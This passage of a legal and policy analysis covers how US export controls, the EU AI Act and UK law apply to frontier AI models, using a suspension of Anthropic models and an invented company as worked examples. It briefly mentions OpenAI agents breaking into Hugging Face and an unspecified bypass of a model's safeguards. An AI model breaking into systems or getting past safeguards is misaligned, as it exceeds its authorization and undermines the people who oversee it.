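Great Britain still uses an older version of the EU's dual-use rules, Regulation 428/2009, alongside its own Export Control Order 2008. Mr. Sanctions' *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026), which reproduces a notice from the government's Export Control Joint Unit, explains that EU dual-use rules continue to apply to exports from Northern Ireland. A laboratory in Belfast must therefore follow different export rules from one in London.

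The older regulation also treats making software or technology available electronically to someone abroad as an export. Both laws therefore apply in the same way to weights copied to Singapore, and both leave it unclear whether hosted access counts as an export.

The joint unit's latest changes to the British lists were due to take effect on December 1, 2026. They cover items including advanced computing and semiconductor equipment, but the notice does not mention model weights. The changes also withdraw a general license for exporting listed items to certain friendly countries, although companies already registered to use it on December 1 may continue until April 1, 2027. A British company that relies on the general license to send listed software to an American partner should move to the replacement license before then.

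Britain's military catch-all is broader than the EU's. In 2022 the government extended it to unlisted items meant for the military and security forces of embargoed countries, and made clear that these include China. The control applies only after the government has informed the exporter. British officials could therefore use it against a transfer of model weights to the Chinese military even if no weapon was involved.

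No British statute requires a developer to submit a frontier model for testing before launch, and the UK AISI's testing is voluntary. In September 2026 the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), asked the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Three days later, in *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), Narayan told Parliament that the length of hacking tasks models could reliably complete had been doubling every five months, and that the most recent models were improving even faster. But when the government answered a parliamentary question on December 3, in Reed and Elmore's *USA* (2026), it pointed to testing and international technical standards and did not mention legislation.

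### Which law applies

The AI Act applies when a provider puts a model on the EU market, while the Dual-Use Regulation applies when something leaves the EU, so a company can have full duties under one and none under the other. Both apply wherever the provider or owner is based. The table is for a model trained with more than 10^25 operations.

| What the company does | AI Act | European export law |
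|---|---|---|
| An American laboratory serves users in Germany from Virginia | Applies in full | Does not apply, because nothing leaves the EU |
| The same laboratory moves weights from Ireland to Singapore | Existing duties continue | An EU export, though usually without a license; US rules apply too |
| A French laboratory licenses closed weights only to a bank in Brazil | Probably does not apply, if the model is never on the EU market | An EU export, with a license only for a listed item or a catch-all use |
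| A British laboratory serves users in Germany from London | Applies in full | British law applies only if hosted access counts as making software available |
| A laboratory publishes open weights to users in the EU | Applies in full | The public-domain note removes list controls |

### When a US order meets a European duty

Suppose an American company provides a hosted model to hospitals and banks in the EU. In March 2027 BIS sends it a letter like the one Anthropic received. The company shuts the model off everywhere, and its European customers lose the service overnight.

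The AI Act does not require a provider to keep selling a model, so the shutdown itself does not breach it. The EU has a "blocking statute" that forbids European companies from complying with certain American sanctions, but lawmakers wrote it for measures such as those against Cuba and Iran. The customers would have to seek any remedy under their contracts.

The provider's other duties continue after it shuts down the service. Commission guidelines, which METR quotes, require risk assessment "continuously for each model throughout its entire lifecycle". The company still has the weights, so it must protect them, and it must report any serious incident that happened before the shutdown. If it has made promises like Anthropic's, it may have to report the same misuse to both US and EU authorities.

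Most of this is compatible with the US order. The Code lets signatories remove information from their Model Reports when national security law requires it.

The laws conflict if the AI Office asks to test the model. The Commission is a foreign person under the EAR, so giving it access could violate the letter, but refusing could lead to a fine of up to 3 percent of turnover. Anthropic did not face this risk in June, because the Commission's enforcement powers had not yet taken effect.

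The company should apply to BIS for a license covering the AI Office and ask the Commission to wait for the decision. The June 26 exemption for Mythos 5 shows that the Commerce Department can restore access for named organizations, although it covered only US companies and federal agencies. The AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts, so an American evaluator with American staff could test the model in the United States. The company would still need BIS to confirm that the evaluator wasn't giving a foreign government indirect access.

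If BIS refused a license, the company could argue that it had not broken European law intentionally or negligently, and Article 101 allows fines only for intentional or negligent violations. That argument would be reasonable if the company had sought a license promptly, but much weaker if it had used the letter as an excuse to ignore the AI Office.

### Official responses to the June suspension

The European Commission publicly objected to the June order but did not claim that it was illegal. It said that the controls "should not be discriminatory", as Bertuzzi reports in *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier called the suspension "a further illustration of why Europe needs to strengthen its technological sovereignty", according to National Technology News' *Anthropic disables flagship AI models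 after US security order*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's digital chief, described Europe as an economic opportunity and not a security risk, as Newman reports in *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI after US blocks Anthropic models* (2026).

A country can object to discrimination between trading partners on legal as well as political grounds. But world trade rules have an exception for national security, and the US government would certainly have invoked it.

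The EU then negotiated with the White House, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). The article says the order cut off the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, but also that ENISA was still in talks about getting Mythos, so it is unclear what access the agency lost.

The British government was more guarded in public. A spokesperson said it was in contact with both Anthropic and the US government and "monitoring the situation closely", according to Q Radio's *Anthropic withdraws access to powerful AI model after US government order*. Narayan wrote that the main lesson was that "access to AI capabilities is crucial". The Next Web reported that Downing Street privately pressed for a British exemption and was told there was "zero chance". The UK AISI had tested both models before launch, but if the report is right, this earned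 Britain no special treatment.

Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that on June 16 the government told the House of Lords it was investing £1.6 billion in Britain's own AI capabilities, including £500 million for British AI companies and £1.1 billion for hardware. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, speaking for the government, said the aim was to develop "technologies that no one else can do without", according to Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls*. The plan seeks bargaining power more than self-sufficiency, and bargaining power seems the more realistic goal. Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug* judged that no British model could match Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and that the gap would not close quickly.

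## Giving access to foreign staff, customers and evaluators

After the June letter, Anthropic shut off Fable 5 for everyone because it could not tell which of its users were foreign persons. Any provider that receives a similar letter will face the same problem and will have to identify the foreign persons among its employees and outside testers as well as its customers.

### Sorting users by nationality

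A provider often knows little more about a consumer than their email address, payment card and IP address. The IP address gives the rough location of the consumer or of the server they connect through.

A user's location does not establish their nationality. A Brazilian student in Boston is a foreign person with an American internet address, while a Texan on holiday in Paris is not a foreign person. Anthropic had to consider both location and nationality because the June letter covered exports "to any destination worldwide" as well as use by foreign persons anywhere. If prompting a hosted model is an export, which was the letter's premise, Anthropic could not serve the Texan in Paris without a license. The only users it could safely have kept were citizens, green-card holders and other protected individuals who were physically in the United States.

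A provider needs documents to find those users. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes a check the company already uses in some cases. The user shows a physical government ID and may have to take a live selfie. A contractor, Persona, collects and holds the images. The check can confirm a user's identity, but many of the accepted documents don't establish whether the user is a foreign person.

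| Evidence | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Internet address | Roughly where the connection comes from | The user's nationality, and sometimes the user's real location |
| Driver's license | Name, age and appearance | Citizenship, in most states |
| US passport | US citizenship | Nothing, but many Americans don't have one |
| Foreign passport | Foreign citizenship | Whether the holder also has US citizenship, a green card or asylum |
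| Business registration number | That a company exists, and where | Who works there |

Gizmodo's *Anthropic's New ID Checks for Claude Won't Save Fable 5* adds that foreigners on visas can get American driver's licenses.

Fable 5 had hundreds of millions of users. Even a good check that misjudged only one person in a thousand would be wrong about 200,000 people out of 200 million. Some would be Americans who lost access, and others would be foreign users whose access broke the rules. A user who passes can also share a password, so the provider would have to repeat the check from time to time.

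The provider would then hold, or pay someone to hold, copies of a very large number of passports. privacypointers, in *The Fable 5 Shutdown*, warns that this would create new duties on how long to keep the documents and who may see them. Users may also resist. Gizmodo reports that Discord, a chat service, dropped a plan to verify ages through Persona after researchers found that Persona had been checking people's biometric data against government watchlists.

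#### Business accounts and resellers

A company organized in Delaware is not a foreign person, but an Indian engineer who works there on a visa is. The provider usually can't tell which employee sent a request, because it arrives with the company's API key. The employer can more easily identify which of its staff are foreign persons, since it has already checked their right to work. The provider would have to rely on the employer's written assurance that only permitted staff will use the model.

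To give that assurance honestly, the employer has to find every route to the model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* lists internal tools, autonomous agents and any other system that passes prompts, code or data to it. A Canadian contractor who has never opened Claude might use it every day through a help-desk program that summarizes complaints. For an agent that runs overnight, the employer has to consider the nationality of the people who read its output.

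Customers may also reach a model through resellers. For example, a customer may use a software company's product that runs on Claude through Amazon's cloud, in which case Anthropic deals with Amazon and never learns the customer's name. Every company in the chain would have to pass the restriction to the next and check that it complied. Greenberg Traurig warns that a supplier could keep sending requests to a suspended model through a managed service or secondary platform.

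The June 26 letter exempted the foreign employees of the organizations it listed, which avoided most of this work. That method works for a hundred or so known customers, but it can't restore access to a consumer product.

### Anthropic's privacy policy

HSF Kramer writes that Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the suspension to say it may collect citizenship and nationality data, presumably to comply with the directive, but the policy's text does not support this claim.

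ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, compared the old and new versions. Anthropic published the new version on June 8, four days before the letter arrived, and it took effect on July 8. It adds a "Verification Data" category, which includes an image of a government ID, information on the ID "such as your ID number and date of birth", and photos or facial measurements. The changes include nothing about citizenship or nationality. The next revision, which ConductAtlas (2026) recorded on July 9, only added a sentence introducing the company.

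Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* explains that the company may ask people to confirm their age or identity. The changes apply only to consumer accounts, not to the Team and Enterprise plans or the developer platform, where the problem of mixed workforces arises. Gizmodo quotes Thariq Shihipar, an Anthropic engineer, as saying that the ID checks were unrelated to Fable or Mythos. Anthropic had announced its work with Persona in April, and that timing supports his account.

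A user who verifies with a passport shows Anthropic their nationality, so the company could hold nationality data on some users. It also states that it uses verification data to meet legal obligations, which could include an export order. But a few passports would not be enough to screen every user. In a separate notice, Anthropic lists nationality and citizenship among the data it collects from job applicants.

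### Foreign researchers and engineers

A laboratory knows its employees far better than its customers, but it also gives employees access to much more. Deemed-export compliance starts with a list of source code, weights and technical documents, with the classification of each. The laboratory then records which employees are foreign persons and which country determines the license requirements for each of them, and compares the two lists. Where a license is necessary, the laboratory either gets one or denies the employee access to the item, with file permissions and logs to prove it.

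The comparison normally causes few problems for a model developer, because most weights and model code are now EAR99 and showing them to a foreign colleague usually needs no license. The difficult items are more specialized, such as designs for advanced chips or technology for developing intrusion software.

A letter like the one Anthropic received changes this immediately, because it covers every foreign employee's use of the model. Mayer Brown notes that, on a broad reading, foreign employees who develop or maintain AI infrastructure could need licenses whether they work inside or outside the United States. Like its customers, a laboratory whose engineers write code with its newest model would also have to find every internal tool that calls the model.

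The June 26 letter exempted Anthropic's foreign staff for Mythos 5 but not for Fable 5, which had more safeguards. On paper, this meant that a Canadian engineer at the company could use Mythos 5 but not Fable 5 for the next four days. Anthropic was building a new classifier for Fable 5 during the suspension, so the restriction may have kept some of its staff from helping to fix the problem that had led to the letter.

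#### The law on hiring

The Immigration and Nationality Act generally forbids laboratories from protecting themselves by hiring only US citizens. Most employers may not reject citizens, recent green-card holders, refugees or people with asylum because of their citizenship status, unless a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it.

Export law rarely requires employers to discriminate by citizenship or immigration status, because BIS's definition of "foreign person" excludes anyone who is a "protected individual" under the Immigration and Nationality Act. Refugees are protected individuals, so an employer that rejects one to comply with export rules breaks the act when the export rules didn't require the rejection. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle Justice Department allegations that it discriminated by unnecessarily requiring green-card holders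 to produce foreign passports for its export checks. It is safer for employers to keep export questions separate from the check on the right to work, and to ask only what the classification of the job's technology makes necessary.

This protection does not cover people on work visas, so a laboratory that fears another letter could hire fewer of them. That would usually be lawful under the act's citizenship rules, but it would exclude many of the researchers the laboratory wants. Rules against national-origin discrimination still apply to the applicants it considers. For example, an engineer who was born in Iran and became a British citizen counts as British under the EAR, so an employer that treats her as Iranian misapplies export law and risks a discrimination claim.

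A letter gives an employer a legal reason to restrict its foreign staff, but only while the letter is in force. Anthropic would have had trouble justifying the same restrictions on July 1, the day after Lutnick withdrew the requirement.

### Evaluators abroad

Testing a model before launch can itself be an export, depending on what the testers receive. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, distinguish three levels of access for private evaluators, and the same levels are useful for government ones:

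- **Black-box access** lets testers send prompts and read the answers.
- **Grey-box access** also shows them some of the model's internal workings, such as the scores it gives to possible next words.
- **White-box access** gives them the weights, architecture, training data and development documents.

If an American laboratory sends its weights to the UK AISI in London for white-box testing, it has exported them, though at present it usually needs no license. If British testers fly to California and examine the weights there, the laboratory has probably made a deemed export to Britain, which usually needs no license either. Grey-box access is harder to classify. The testers don't get the weights, but what they see may reveal enough about how the model works to count as technology.

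If the laboratory hosts the testing, it can log what testers do and end their access when the work is finished. On the ordinary wording of the EAR, black-box testing from London is not an export of the model. However, cyber testers deliberately ask for the answers most likely to be controlled, such as detailed instructions for developing intrusion software. Before testing begins, the laboratory should confirm that the license exception for intrusion software technology covers the testers.

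Hosting would not help a laboratory that had received a letter like Anthropic's, because the UK AISI and the European Commission are both foreign persons. It also would not satisfy a White House request not to share a model at all.

#### The request to keep models from the UK AISI

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) until the US government had tested them. Politico reported that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*), and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, sees this as part of a pattern in which Anthropic twice declined to submit a model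 within a month.

A senior administration official said the government wanted to secure US systems before partners got the models, and that it expected to go first "because they're American companies". Securing US systems first makes sense when a model can find unknown flaws in government software. But British agencies use much of the same software, and the UK AISI can help find the flaws. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit the institute's pre-release testing with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities.

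The official also said that existing policy is for the US to review every new frontier model first. The UK AISI and the US government both tested Fable 5's safeguards before launch, but nobody has published which started first. If American reviewers take 30 days and British reviewers begin afterwards, the developer must either postpone the launch or leave the British little time before it.

The administration reversed the request within weeks, according to the Telegraph. On October 12, the Straits Times published a Reuters account of that report, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which said representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic had not responded to requests for comment. A day later, Conner still listed as an open question whether the unpublished US framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

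The evidence of a request is good, but the evidence of its withdrawal is weaker, and no public rule settles the matter. A developer that wants the UK AISI to test an unreleased model should ask the US officials handling its review for a written answer. It should separately ask BIS whether any part of the test needs a license, because the cyber director's office does not run export controls.

The UK AISI can't require laboratories to give it access to their models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that it depends on the laboratories' goodwill, and the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the institute's lack of statutory powers as a gap. A British law could make it harder for a laboratory to refuse access for commercial reasons, but the laboratory would still have to get any American license it needed, and a company subject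 to both countries' laws might have to break one of them.

### What customers can prepare

Customers can best protect themselves by knowing which of their systems would stop working if a model became unavailable. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to find every integration that could call a frontier model, including those that use an alias or switch models automatically. This matters most for software that always adopts the newest model. Fable 5 became unavailable three days after its release, which interrupted service for businesses that had upgraded automatically but not for those that had stayed on Claude Opus 4.8.

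The customer can then choose a substitute and test it in advance. Beyond technical testing, the substitute may need new checks under the customer's data rules, its promises to clients or the regulations for its industry. Greenberg Traurig also recommends recording when access stopped and which model replaced the old one.

Contracts can reduce the cost of a shutdown by providing for notice, fee reductions and help with moving, as Spencer Fane recommends. They should also cover restrictions that bar only some of the customer's staff from using the model. Otherwise, the customer may keep paying for 1,000 users when only 700 can log in. The contract should specify who checks the staff's status and who pays if the check is wrong.

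These measures have limits:

- A notice clause can't give a customer more warning than the provider gets. Anthropic had at most a few hours.
- Another model from the same provider helps only if the order leaves it alone. Opus 4.8 stayed available in June, but a later letter could cover a whole family of models.
- A second American provider could receive a letter as well.
- BIS can't recall an open-weight model that the customer has already downloaded, but the model may be less capable, and the customer needs hardware to run it.
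- The end of an order may not restore every service at once. Anthropic reopened its own products on July 1 but promised only to restore access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft "as quickly as possible".

A provider can also promise to challenge a suspension order in court. Microsoft has made that pledge for its cloud operations in Europe, covering orders from any government, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary by Louise Marie Hurel for the British defense think tank RUSI. The pledge may discourage such an order, but it would keep the service running only if a judge suspended the order quickly. Legion's lawsuit produced no reported ruling before Fable 5 became available again.

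### When security officials decide who gets access

Hurel argues that governments and laboratories are "securitising" access to advanced models. She means that they treat access as a threat too urgent for ordinary politics, so a small group decides without the usual debate and disclosure. She expects three consequences.

Access rules are fragmented, with each laboratory and government setting its own terms. Hurel contrasts the classified American threshold with the EU's AI Office, whose power to demand access comes from a published law. Private evaluators still have no agreed definition of adequate access.

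Everyone outside the United States loses access. Hurel expects excluded countries to build their own models or turn to open Chinese ones, as Singapore's national program has done with Alibaba's Qwen. Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* argues that the June order undercut the administration's own plan to spread American AI abroad.

Hurel considers **capture** the most serious risk. Without a common standard, each company bargains alone with the government, and officials can shape what it sells. Early cooperation can bring contracts and trusted-partner status, which make it harder to refuse officials' requests. Refusing is harder still for a company already in a dispute with Washington.

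The government's case for deciding this way is that it needs speed and secrecy. Officials who believe a foreign military could use a model next week can't wait for public comments, and publishing the test for dangerous cyber skills could help people train models to evade it. Hurel accepts that frontier AI deserves some security attention and that some criteria may have to stay classified. She also accepts that standards bodies move slowly, and suggests first agreeing on a minimum level of disclosure.

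Secrecy is easier to defend for the details of a cyber test than for the rest of the process. An attacker would learn almost nothing from knowing who decides, how long a restriction lasts and how an excluded user can appeal. In the case of the September request, Britain's testers apparently lost access and regained it without any public rule explaining either decision.

The evidence for exclusion is the weakest. Singapore had chosen Qwen before June, and countries already had commercial reasons to want their own models, so an 18-day suspension can explain only part of that shift. The evidence for capture is stronger. Anthropic got Fable 5 back after making commitments in private talks, and other developers cannot read the full terms to see what they might have to offer.

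## A worked example: one model taken through all the rules

Tarnbrook is an invented company with its headquarters in San Francisco, a training cluster in Texas and annual revenue of $1 billion. It runs a research office in London, owns servers in Singapore and has customers in the EU. One of its engineers in California is an Indian citizen on a work visa, which makes her a foreign person. The dates below are invented too, but the rules are those of early December 2026.

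Tarnbrook's new model has 1.8 trillion parameters and uses 500 billion of them on each token. The company trains it on 40 trillion tokens over 120 days, from October 1, 2026, to January 28, 2027.

### The compute calculation

The usual estimate is six operations per active parameter per token:

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26

Using all 1.8 trillion parameters in the calculation would give 4.3 × 10^26, which is too high because the model does not use most of them for any given token. China's size test, however, counts all the parameters.

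Tarnbrook also plans a smaller model, which uses all of its 100 billion parameters on each of 20 trillion tokens:

6 × (1 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25

| Rule | Threshold | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | More than 10^25 operations | Crosses, at 12 times the threshold | Crosses, by 20 percent |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Crosses, by 20 percent | Does not cross |
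| China's draft, compute test | At least 10^26 operations | Crosses | Does not cross |
| China's draft, size test | At least 2 trillion parameters | Does not cross | Does not cross |
| China's draft, ranking test | World's top ten | Unknown until others rank it | Probably does not cross |
| Former US list entry 4E091 | At least 10^26 operations, closed weights | No effect since November 19, 2026 | No effect |
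| Executive Order 14409 | Classified test of cyber capabilities | No calculation can tell | No calculation can tell |

The Chinese rows matter only if the developer is exporting from China.

Two of these results are close to the thresholds. If Tarnbrook had stopped training the large model at 33 trillion tokens, the model would have stayed just under 10^26 and Tarnbrook would have had no obligations under California's rules. The small model would have stayed under the EU threshold at 16 trillion tokens. A company that plans to stop just below a threshold should leave some margin, because the formula covers only the main training run and later fine-tuning could push the total over.

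The US question can't be settled by a similar calculation. The NSA's threshold is secret, and it measures how well a model can hack, which depends on what the model learned as well as how much computing power went into it. The small model could cross the threshold if Tarnbrook trained it heavily on software flaws, and the large one could fall short. In *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, the law firm Latham & Watkins therefore tells developers of models with strong cyber skills to expect to ask the government.

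The answer may not last, either. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) points out that officials must maintain the test as well as develop it, presumably to keep up with frontier models. If they tell Tarnbrook in February that the large model is not covered, the company shouldn't assume that an August upgrade will also be exempt.

Tarnbrook's own hacking tests are its best guide to whether officials will take an interest in the large model. They probably will if it does about as well as GPT-5.6 did on public benchmarks, since they asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6's launch.

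### Exports before the launch

Tarnbrook exports the model several times before any customer uses it. It copies the weights to London for safety research and to Singapore to prepare for launch. It also gives the engineer in California a copy, which is probably a deemed export to India. These exports normally don't need a license, because the weights are EAR99. Tarnbrook should still check each recipient and keep records of the checks and the classification, since it would need them within hours if BIS sent it a letter.

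Tarnbrook fine-tunes a copy of the model to write attack code so that it can test the model's safeguards. ECCN 4D004 might cover that copy. Until Tarnbrook has classified it, the copy should stay in Texas, and only staff who are not foreign persons should have access to it.

If the London researchers improve the weights and send them to Singapore, the transfer is a British export and is also subject to US export rules. It would usually need no license under either country's rules.

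Tarnbrook can receive the chips in its Singapore servers without a license because its headquarters are in the United States, provided that its supplier reports the shipment. But Morrison Foerster describes the new requirement as covering transfers "to or within" Singapore. If Tarnbrook later sells its old servers to a Singaporean company, that sale needs a license even though the chips never leave the city.

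The AI Act applies in full when the model is served to EU customers from Singapore. This does not involve EU export law, because the weights have never been in the EU.

### The calendar

| Date | Step | Status | Can Tarnbrook reverse it after launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 15, 2026 | Notify the European Commission | Compulsory | No |
| January 28, 2027 | Training ends | | |
| February 1 | Ask US officials whether the model is covered | Voluntary | No, they now know about the model |
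| February 8 | Copy the weights to London and Singapore | Tarnbrook's choice, with any license it needs | Yes, by deleting copies it controls |
| March 1 | Give the US government access | Voluntary | Partly: access can end, but officials keep what they learned |
| March 31 | Give trusted partners access | Voluntary | Yes |
| By April 13 | Publish the California report | Compulsory | No, though Tarnbrook can correct it |
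| By April 13 | Give the EU's AI Office a Model Report | Part of a voluntary code, but the risk assessment behind it is compulsory | No |
| April 13 | Launch with hosted access | Tarnbrook's choice | Yes |

The EU notification comes before training because Tarnbrook reserved chips for the whole run on September 1, 2026, and knew then that it would cross 10^25. It had two weeks from that day to notify, until September 15. The run passed the threshold after ten days, on about October 10. A company that counted its two weeks from then would have filed on October 24, more than five weeks late.

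The government's 30 days end when partners get access, so Tarnbrook picks March 31 for partners and counts back to March 1 for the government. Partners then get 13 days, as long as GPT-5.6's limited stage, but no rule sets that length, so the company would be unwise to advertise the April 13 release date in advance.

Voluntary steps account for all 43 days between March 1 and April 13. Tarnbrook could legally skip them and launch as soon as its California and EU paperwork was ready. Its main reason not to skip them, apart from what the testers might find, is Kessler's warning that BIS has tools for dealing with developers that avoid the review.

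Some of the steps interfere with each other:

- Tarnbrook's revenue is above $500 million, so its California report must summarize what outside evaluators did. The federal review is confidential and the NSA's test is classified. The company should settle with officials in February what it may publish about their work, because April would be too late to argue about it.
- If a trusted partner is a German bank, Tarnbrook has arguably put the model on the EU market on March 31. The Model Report would then be due that day. California's report could be due early as well, if giving partners the model counts as deploying it. The cautious course is to finish both reports by the end of March.
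- The London office would like the UK AISI to test the model. If US officials insist on going first and the British testers have to wait until March 31, they get 13 days.

New York's amended RAISE Act will also be in force by April.

The small model has fewer deadlines. Tarnbrook must still notify the EU, because it knows from its plans that the training run will end above 10^25. It can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, and by 2027 that argument might well be reasonable, since a model of that size could be weaker than open models anyone can download. Tarnbrook doesn't have to file a report with California. Whether it should ask US officials about the model depends on how the model does in the company's own hacking tests.

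### If Tarnbrook publishes the weights

Suppose that on April 13 Tarnbrook posts the large model's weights for anyone to download. The step in the last row of the calendar then becomes irreversible, so any test that could change the company's mind, including tests with the safeguards removed, has to finish before April 13.

The federal review may not be available to Tarnbrook, because the framework reportedly excludes open-weight models. The order has no such exclusion, so the company can still request a review in February. If officials decline, the March 1 and March 31 steps no longer apply, and Tarnbrook could publish the weights six weeks earlier than it could launch a hosted model. It would do better to spend some of that time on outside testing it arranges itself. Its duties in California and the EU stay the same.

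Export rules apply to the model until Tarnbrook posts it on April 13. If Tarnbrook sends the weights to a cloud company in Dubai on April 6 so that the company can offer the model from the first day, Tarnbrook must first check the company against the Entity List. The private version that writes attack code stays under the EAR after April 13.

If a foreign host offers the model on April 10, before Tarnbrook has posted anything, someone has sent the weights abroad while the export rules still applied, and may have given them to a recipient nobody checked. A download page that asks for the user's country and turns some people away is a less obvious warning sign, because Tarnbrook may then still be exporting the weights with every download.

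### If BIS requires a license three days after launch

Suppose the launch is hosted, as in the calendar, and on April 16 Tarnbrook receives a letter with the same terms as Anthropic's. The voluntary review in March does not prevent this. Tarnbrook can reverse the launch but not the letter.

The company has a few hours to deal with at least four groups:

- **EU customers** lose access, because they are abroad and most are foreign persons.
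- **The London office** loses access too, including any Americans who work there, since the letter covers exports to every destination.
- **The engineer in California** can no longer open the weights or use the model, even through an internal tool that checks her code.
- **The Singapore servers** stop running the model. A copy of the weights is already there, and deleting it would be simplest. If Tarnbrook keeps it, the copy should stay encrypted, with the key in the United States, because local technicians are foreign persons and could otherwise open the file.

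On the first evening, Tarnbrook will probably shut the model off for everyone, as Anthropic did, because it can't identify the users in the United States who are still allowed to use it. Its business customers could regain access first, since they can check their own staff.

The European duties continue during the shutdown. If the developer signed the EU code and filed only an interim Model Report at launch, it has 15 business days to deliver the full report, which here means May 4. An 18-day suspension, like Fable 5's, would also end on May 4. The staff who understand the model's risks would therefore be finishing the European report while negotiating with Washington.

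After the shutdown, Tarnbrook should search its logs for any request that still gets an answer. Any such answer probably means that someone missed a route to the model, and the request is more likely to come from software than from a person. The source might be the London office's overnight code checker, or a customer's product that calls the model under another name. Tarnbrook can find missed routes earlier by holding a drill in March. If nobody can list, within an hour, every foreign person with access and every program that calls the model, the company isn't ready for a letter.

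### If the developer is Chinese

In the last variation, the company's headquarters are in Chengdu. Everything else in the large-model case stays the same, including the offices in London and California. We assume for now that the company trains the model in China.

The model meets one of China's three tests, by a margin of 20 percent. That margin could disappear before the rules are final. Lawyers who took part in the discussions told Yuyuan Tantian that officials had kept adjusting the technical criteria for some AI entries since a draft several months earlier. MOFCOM also promises to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced. A model that needs a license in April 2027 might not need one a year later, so the company should check the current text before each transfer.

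The same actions now have different consequences:

| What the company does | Tarnbrook, headquartered in San Francisco | The company in Chengdu |
|---|---|---|
| Serves EU customers through an API | US export law probably does not treat access as an export | China's draft leaves it out of the controls |
| Copies weights to its own servers in Singapore | An export that usually needs no license | Registration if a foreign affiliate receives rights to the technology; after adoption, a license that can be automatic |
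| Gives the London office the weights | An export that usually needs no license | Registration if the office is a separate British company with rights to use them; after adoption, a license |
| Buys advanced chips for Singapore | No US license, if the supplier reports | A US license |

The California engineer's work becomes harder to classify. When the Chengdu team sends her the weights, they leave China, so the company has to check whether the transfer requires registration. Once the weights are in the United States, they are subject to the EAR. If she improves the model and sends it back, she is exporting it from the United States to China. The weights are EAR99, so the export may not need a license, but it would need one if her employer were on the Entity List or she knew that the model was for military intelligence.

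The company might prefer to rent chips in Singapore and train there. On H100s running at 40 percent of their top speed on 16-bit numbers, a 120-day run would take about 29,000 chips. Each chip performs about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second at full speed, and 120 days is about 1.04 × 10^7 seconds:

1.2 × 10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 1.04 × 10^7) ≈ 29,000

The US limit for a data center with Chinese customers works out to about 760 H100s. This run would use about 38 times the limit, and the small model, at about 2,900 chips, would use nearly four times the limit, so the data center would need a US license to train either one. China's own compute and size tests would not cover the small model, and the company could send its weights abroad without a Chinese license unless the model ranked in the top ten or was trained on sensitive data.

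The EU steps and their dates stay the same. The US review plays little part, since a Chinese company has little reason to offer its model to the NSA. If the company also launches in mainland China, it must complete the internet regulator's security assessment and filing.

If the company misses a step required by China, its contracts will probably show it first. If the Singapore affiliate has a signed agreement to use the model and nobody can find a registration form with an earlier date, the company has skipped registration. After the new catalogue takes effect, even a draft contract with prices in it is a problem if there is no letter of intent from the authorities on file, unless the license is automatic.

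## Proposals for changing how the two regimes fit together

No rule connects voluntary review with export control, so completing the review does not protect a developer from a BIS letter. The administration wants to keep this arrangement. Others would create a power to block unsafe models, publish an export control that applies to every developer, extend export law to remote access, or let the government order an emergency shutdown. Five questions help to compare these proposals:

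- Does the rule cover misuse by Americans as well as by foreigners?
- Can a developer know in advance whether the rule covers its model?
- Can a provider comply without sorting its users by nationality?
- Does the rule cover open weights?
- Can a developer challenge a decision?

### Why nationality is a poor guide to a model flaw

The June letter came after someone found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anyone who knows a bypass like that can use it, whether they are a criminal in Ohio or in Moscow. Under the letter's terms, the American criminal could have kept using the model, although in practice Anthropic had to shut everyone out.

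A nationality rule also excludes foreign staff who could help repair the flaw. Rozenshtein argues that if such controls lasted, American laboratories would find it very hard to hire the foreign talent they depend on.

The best argument for the rule is that police can arrest the criminal in Ohio but usually can't arrest a foreign intelligence officer. But they can make an arrest only after the attack, and only if investigators can work out who did it.

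Nationality is a better basis for controls when the danger comes from who holds the technology. A capable model's weights would help a foreign military even if the model had no flaws, and so would advanced chips. A nationality rule works best when it names particular countries and applies to suppliers that know their customers. It can then stop a sale to Chinese military intelligence without barring a British engineer from using her own employer's model.

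### Keeping review voluntary, with export powers in reserve

The administration's approach lets officials respond quickly to a technology that changes every few months. The NSA can revise its test without asking Congress, and a letter takes effect the day it arrives. The Commerce Department could drop the Fable 5 requirement after 18 days, whereas Congress might have taken years to amend a statute.

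In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, concedes part of this case. He writes that regulators often lack the information they need, and that laws written in 2023 or 2024 could have created pointless paperwork while missing the most important risks.

Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat at Kessler's July hearing, raised the main objection. He complained that the government increasingly makes policy through private letters to single companies instead of rules that apply equally to everyone, S&P Global reports. Kessler told another member that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". But Meeks's objection is more about whether companies can read the rules than about how many there are. The administration could answer much of it by publishing the review framework and its grounds for sending letters.

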